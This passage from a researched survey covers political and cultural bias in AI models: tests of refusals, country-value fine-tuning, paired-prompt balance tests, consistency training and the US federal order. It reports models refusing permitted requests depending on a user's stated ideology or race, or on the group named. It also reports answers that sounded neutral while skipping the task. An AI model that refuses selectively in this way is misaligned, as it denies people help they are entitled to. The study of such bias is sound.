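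Yadav and colleagues single out Llama 3.1 8B for censorship. It refused 27% of the reduced prompts when failed answers, such as irrelevant ones, are excluded. But 87% of its answers were failures, so refusals made up just 3.5% of the total. The models refused prompts about China and Russia most often and those about the United States and France least often, which resembles the pattern in the flyers and poems. The researchers nevertheless conclude that refusals don't differ across countries, because a model that often complied with prompts about one country tended to comply with prompts about the others.

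### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Some models answer a question for one user and refuse it for another. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave models questions from American, British and Australian election surveys, each with a short biography of the user. The 2,700 biographies varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and education. Most of the models hardly ever refused, but two recent ones were more likely to refuse conservatives:

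| Stated ideology | Llama 4 Scout | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 13.5% | 25.5% |
| Neutral | 7.0% | 11.9% |
| Liberal | 3.1% | 16.2% |

Claude also refused liberals more often than neutral users, so part of the pattern may be a tendency to refuse anyone who states a political affiliation. That wouldn't explain why it refused conservatives most. The subject mattered even more, as Claude refused 72% of the questions on abortion and 2.5% of those on Ukraine. Both models also refused white users more often than users of any other race. Llama 3.1 8B, an older, smaller model, refused Indigenous users most often.

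GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused less often, and no characteristic of the user changed their refusal rates by more than five percentage points. Gemini's figures are slightly misleading because it often wrote a long overview without giving the requested rating. Its answers lacked a usable rating for 47% of the conservative users and 37% of the liberal ones.

A user's stated race can also affect refusals outside politics. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two small open models, from Google and Alibaba, refused more often when users said they were Black. Haq and Saldías also describe an older study in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 withheld information more often from users whose biographies mentioned little education, poor English or a home outside the United States.

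Refusals in older models also depended on which group the request was about. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused requests about Jews and Muslims more often than requests about any other religious group. Among nationalities, requests about Americans, Canadians and French people had some of the lowest refusal rates. This could reflect a judgment about which groups most need protection, which a model might learn from its training text or from a developer's examples.

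### What a refusal expresses

Researchers can test why a model refuses a request by changing one detail at a time. If it won't write a flyer against the Thai king, they could add that the user lives in Brisbane and will hand it out there. If the model then agrees, it probably refused at first because of the risk to the user. If it still refuses, but writes the same flyer against King Charles, it is treating the two kings differently for some reason other than the user's safety, and a learned taboo becomes more likely.

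A model may also decline because it lacks information. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes said that there was no good reason to protest against Japan's prime minister, and wrote in its reasoning that it didn't know why anyone would. Giving it facts about his record should change that answer, but not one that comes from a rule against political opinions. Uncertainty is a reasonable reason to refuse to judge a little-known politician, but a poor one to refuse to write a flyer from complaints the user has supplied.

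Even a refusal that protects the user involves a value judgment, because it puts safety ahead of political expression. A user in Bangkok may understand the risk better than the model does and want the flyer anyway. The model could explain the law and then help, leaving the decision to the user.

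## What happens when developers and governments try to correct the lean

Developers can change a model's refusals and opinions, but they first have to decide what the answers should be. So far they have aimed to match a country's survey answers, a midpoint between the two sides of American politics, or a company's own written principles. The US government has also set a standard for the models it buys.

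### Asking a model to answer as someone from another country

The easiest correction is to tell the model in the prompt to answer as a person from, say, Jordan, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Tao and colleagues, who had found GPT models closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, tried this in 2024. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that in later GPT versions it brought the answers closer to survey results for 71 to 81% of countries but didn't help for the others.

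Wedgwood and colleagues measured the effect on newer models, using the World Values Survey in 13 countries. Distances run from 0 to 1:

| Model | Distance from the country's people, plain English question | Distance when told to answer as one of them | How far the answers moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.344 | 0.313 | 0.193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.311 | 0.291 | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.368 | 0.309 | 0.216 |
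| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | 0.297 | 0.216 |

The prompt changed the answers a lot but brought them only slightly closer to those of the country's people. GPT-5.4's answers moved by 0.193 but ended up only 0.031 closer, so most of the movement went in the wrong direction, overshot, or cancelled out. Asking in the country's language without naming the country moved three of the four models' answers slightly further away.

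Answers improved most on religion, gender roles and work, and hardly at all on democracy and trust in institutions. The models may be relying on countries' reputations, since a country is probably better known abroad for its religion than for how much its people trust the courts. Wedgwood and colleagues also cite earlier work in which prompts of this kind led a model to justify its answers with stereotypes.

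### Training on a country's survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so users don't have to ask for a particular outlook. Czolgowski and Iyasele tested fine-tuning on one survey question, how important God is in a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. They gave three small models 63 profiles of people from China, Slovakia and the United States, such as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, and collected 100 answers for each.

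They measured how far people's answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the model's, and divided by 9, the greatest possible distance. Suppose half of a group answers 1 and half answers 10, while the model always answers 5. Half the people would have to move 4 steps and half 5, so the distance is 4.5/9, or 0.5.

The five profiles that Bielik, a Polish model, matched worst were all American. The researchers trained it on the most common answers that Americans fitting those profiles gave to 236 survey questions, none about religion. The training took 14 minutes on one graphics processor using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. On the question about God, the distance between Bielik's answers and those of the five profiles fell by 17% on average.

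The same training worsened the match for 20 of the 23 Chinese profiles, by an average of 50% across all 23. Bielik's five worst matches were now all older Chinese people. The training had raised the answers for almost everyone. This improved the Slovak profiles because Slovaks' average answer (6.4) is close to Americans' (6.7), while the Chinese average is 2.8.

Czolgowski and Iyasele believe that Bielik learned something about American culture from the other questions. But a simple habit of choosing higher numbers would produce the same improvement and the same damage. Their attempt to train Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on Chinese answers also suggests that the method doesn't reliably teach a culture. The distance rose for four of the five Chinese profiles they were trying to improve. In the example they show, the model's answers became even more religious, although more than half of the Chinese respondents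 had answered 1.

#### Sri Lankan values in Sinhala

Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, tried a more ambitious version for Sri Lanka. They surveyed 205 volunteers online in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 possible values, and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. GPT-5-Mini then searched Sri Lankan news articles for situations involving these values and wrote about 150,000 short examples, each explaining how a situation supported a value. The researchers machine-translated the examples into Sinhala and trained three base models on most of them, along with 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala.

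The test consisted of 1,000 questions, each with two statements. A model had to say whether the first, the second, both or neither was justifiable. These are the percentages of correct answers in English and Sinhala combined:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all parameters trained | 61.0% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, LoRA | 61.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, LoRA | 64.5% | 73.6% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, LoRA | 73.4% | 56.9% |

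Some of the improvement has little to do with values. Before training, 18.2% of Qwen3.5-4B's answers were unusable because they didn't follow the required format. Of the usable answers, 74.6% were correct (61.0/81.8), so learning the format could account for about half of the model's gain. The general Sinhala instructions may also have helped. The published comparison doesn't include a model trained on those instructions alone, so we can't tell from it how much the Sri Lankan examples contributed.

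Google's Gemma 4 scored 95.3% without any of this training. It is a much larger model, and it may simply be better at Sinhala and at following instructions. The listed values include health, generosity and hospitality, which people in most countries would endorse, so a high score doesn't require much knowledge of Sri Lanka.

The choice of target also left people out. A value that matters greatly to a minority could fail to reach 50%, and 205 volunteers are too few to represent the country's smaller ethnic and religious groups. Tamil speakers could take the survey in their own language, but the training examples and the test exist only in Sinhala and English, though Muthugala and colleagues plan to add Tamil.

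### How a closer match can erase disagreement

A model can agree more with a country's people on average while losing the differences between them. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. A model that answers yes for everyone will agree with 60% of them. A model that matches the 60/40 split but assigns the answers at random will agree with only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, on average. The model that ignores the minority therefore gets a higher score when the score is based on agreement.

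Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on answers from 14 countries in the World Values Survey. They measured alignment as the similarity between a model's answer for a described person and that person's real answer, and diversity as the average difference between answers for people from different countries. On a scale from 0 to 100, real people scored 37.9 for diversity and the original models scored between 17.5 and 31.2. Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by up to 11.9 points, but reduced diversity to below 11 in all of them. In one version of Google's Gemma 2, diversity fell to 0.5, so the model gave almost the same answers whatever country the person came from.

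The models had learned to give popular answers. People chose the most common answer to a question 50% of the time, while most of the fine-tuned models chose it more often, with one reaching 58%. On a question about trusting people of another nationality, 54% of respondents said they trusted them somewhat, but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "Do not trust very much" every time. Leaving Americans and Australians out of the training data didn't prevent the loss, so an excess of Western answers can't be the main cause.

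The researchers tested only supervised fine-tuning, and only on models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models, or a training method that explicitly rewards the right mix of answers, might do better. But the result is a reason to distrust any claim of cultural improvement based only on an average score.

### Company tests of political balance

In American politics, companies have tried to balance two sides rather than match survey answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from an angry liberal question to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

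The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models' scores were about 30% lower. Angry liberal questions produced more biased answers than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show any sign of political bias. That estimate counts every answer, including recipes and computer code, so bias could be much more common among political answers. If one answer in 1,000 were about politics, up to 10% of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

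Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares models' answers to paired requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay supporting a party's health policy and one supporting its rival's. The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers in each pair were equally thorough, engaged and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

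Anthropic ran the Claude models with its own system prompt, which tells them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The choice of judge mattered less. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdict on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The two judges disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

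Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, later ran Anthropic's pairs on newer models. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% for GPT-5.5, 82% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 53% for Grok 4.3. xAI's Grok scored much lower than in Anthropic's test, but the set-ups may have differed, so the model itself may not have changed that much. Anthropic still tests new models for political balance, and its documentation for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on bias and integrity.

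#### What paired prompts can and cannot detect

A model might write three careful paragraphs for gun control and three bullet points for gun rights. Each answer can look reasonable by itself, so a user who saw only one could not see the difference. Comparing the two answers shows whether the model puts more effort into one side, refuses one side more often, or adds warnings to only one.

Tests that compare a model's answers to paired prompts from opposing sides can't show whether either answer is true. A model could pass by inventing statistics for both sides, and might fail for making a stronger case for vaccination than against it, even though the evidence favors vaccination. Whoever writes the pairs also decides which positions deserve equal treatment, and the tests omit positions that neither side holds.

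Pairs of one-sided requests also cannot show how a model answers a neutral question. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still describe the minimum wage from one party's point of view when a user asks how it works. OpenAI's test includes neutral questions, but it grades each answer separately, so it can miss differences in how the model treats the two sides. Both tests use single questions and mostly American politics, so they would not detect a model that gradually adapts its answers to a user's politics over a long conversation, or the refusals to criticise the Thai king that the Oversight Board found.

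### Training for consistency

Phan and colleagues wanted to train a model to treat both sides alike, and to measure bias in tone as well as in effort. They drew up 50 pairs of subjects from opposite sides of American politics, such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism, and made the same request about each subject in a pair. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote a long attack on Christianity that listed ten kinds of harm. When asked to do the same for Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticised particular laws and movements instead.

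A judge model compared the tone of the two answers, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective examples and one-sided caveats. It also rated how helpful each answer was, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score for balance by refusing everything.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, with reinforcement learning on roughly 1,000 requests. For half of them, the model earned a reward for being helpful. For the other half, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer on each topic. It then placed the trained model's answer between the two on a five-point scale, and the middle earned the most. The reward for these requests was

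reward = balance × helpfulness

Multiplying the scores for balance and helpfulness prevents a model from scoring well by refusing to answer. Suppose a refusal scores 1 for balance and 0 for helpfulness, while a useful but slanted answer scores 0.3 and 0.6. Adding the scores would favour the refusal, by 1 to 0.9, while multiplying them favours the useful answer, by 0.18 to 0.

| Model | Balance in tone | Helpfulness |
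|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model beat every large commercial model in the study on this test, which is unsurprising because its training rewarded almost the same qualities that the test measures. Its rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's pairs, which other people wrote, is better evidence. Instructions worked less well than training in this comparison. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, balance improved but helpfulness fell by about as much.

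The target was the midpoint between two answers written by Gemini. If Gemini's right-leaning answers are caricatures, or milder than its left-leaning ones, the trained model will learn a skewed midpoint. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked sample answers from several models before choosing Gemini's. They also accept that the midpoint on an issue may not be what most people want. They suggest instead training a model on the conclusions of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly chosen people who study an issue and recommend a policy.

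### What companies write down

Both companies also publish principles for political questions. OpenAI says in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, that ChatGPT should be objective by default, with the user in control. It used this standard of objectivity to write its bias test. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Political neutrality is not one of the five values. The closest are honesty and human agency, which could conflict if a user asks for a persuasive essay based on a false claim.

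Anthropic wants Claude not to volunteer political opinions, to use neutral terms, and to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. It also wants Claude to be accurate and to give several perspectives where people lack "empirical or moral consensus". Since early 2024, the company has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit written character traits. One of these traits is answering in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal.

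Political neutrality can conflict with accuracy. If one party denies a well-established fact, a model that states the fact plainly will sound like the other party. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants the model to have, Claude should be reticent where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is unclear, but should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. Applying this rule still requires someone to decide which questions call for reticence and which for plain speech.

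A written policy also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused survey questions from conservatives more often than from liberals, although Anthropic had been training models on these traits for years. The principles apply only to Anthropic's own products, and companies that build on Claude can give it a political point of view, within Anthropic's usage rules.

### The American order on "woke AI"

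In July 2025 President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful, which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral and not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

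The order covers only what the government buys, whereas China's content rules apply to public chatbots. Companies can still offer any model to the public, but few large developers would want to maintain a separate one for the government, so the order could also affect the chatbots the public uses.

Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that companies still didn't know how to comply in October 2025. In guidance issued that December, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to ask sellers for documents such as acceptable use policies and model descriptions. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. The guidance relies mainly on disclosure and sets no pass mark on a test of bias, so a company can comply without proving that its model is neutral.

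OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests within four months of the order, and Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign. The order may well have encouraged them to publish, but it can't be the only reason for the work, because Anthropic had already been reporting assessments of political bias since February 2025.

The order is not ideologically neutral itself, because it labels ideas from one side of American politics as dogma and none from the other. A government with the opposite views could use the same wording against different ideas. The two principles can also conflict. An accurate answer about racial differences in home ownership might mention past discrimination, which an official could regard as either historical accuracy or dogma.

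### What neutrality requires

The tests by OpenAI and Anthropic are based on the idea that a fair procedure can make a model neutral. On this view, people don't need to agree on the right policy for abortion or taxes, only that a model should give each side equally good help. Stray and colleagues' measure of equal approval rests on the same reasoning. The advantage of a procedure is that outsiders can check it and people who disagree about everything else might accept it.

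Training a model towards the midpoint between two sides makes its centre depend on where those sides stand. If one party wants a minimum wage of $10 and the other wants $20, the model will treat $15 as the centre. If the second party raises its demand to $30, the centre moves to $20, although nobody has learned anything new about wages. Parties and campaigners could therefore shift the model's idea of balance by becoming more extreme. Helping both sides equally is less vulnerable to this, but someone must still decide when a new demand counts as a side.

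Others think a model should follow the evidence even if the result looks partisan. If one party is wrong about the climate more often than the other, an accurate model will seem to lean toward the other party, and correcting this would make it less accurate. The AI ethics researcher Thilo Hagendorff goes further and considers a left-leaning bias inevitable. He argues that right-wing ideologies can conflict with the aim of making models harmless, helpful and honest, according to The Register's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 has 30% less political bias*.

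This defence covers only part of the lean. Fulay and colleagues trained models to prefer true statements, and those models leaned left much more strongly on labour unions than on climate change. Evidence can show what unions do to wages, but it can't settle how to weigh higher wages for members against higher prices for everyone else. Hagendorff's argument also depends on what counts as harm. Left and right disagree about that, so a developer that treats its own view as fact will mistake a political preference for accuracy.

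If values differ between societies, a model could instead reflect the values of the public it serves. The fine-tuning for Sri Lanka follows this idea, and *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* argues that models can't be trusted with political language unless they adapt to local concepts. In the paper's example, Wolof speakers in Senegal use the word *demokaraasi* more for solidarity and collective security than for a choice between candidates. A model that treats the word as equivalent to the English "democracy" will misinterpret what they say, even if its Wolof is fluent.

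But people within a country also disagree, and a model that mirrors the majority will give a gay man in a conservative country his neighbours' opinion of him. Where the government censors the press, the model may end up mirroring the government's views. A model could avoid some of this by describing public opinion without adopting it, so that a user in Cairo could learn what most Egyptians think and still get advice that fits his own values. Wedgwood and colleagues found that three of their four models came closest to a country's survey answers when asked to predict them.

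The remaining proposal is to give up on a single fair model and let people choose among many. De Bie's preference for rules against monopolies fits this proposal. Researchers have also built the choice into a single system, OpinionGPT, which Czolgowski and Iyasele describe. It makes its biases visible instead of trying to remove them. It has 11 sets of added parameters, each trained on the views of a group defined by its region, politics, gender or age, and users pick which group to hear from.

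It would also let people avoid every view they dislike. Many would probably choose a model that agrees with them. Many others would probably keep the default, which would then matter as much as it does now. More companies wouldn't necessarily bring more variety. GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok come from four competitors in two countries, yet they all distorted European welfare budgets in the same way.
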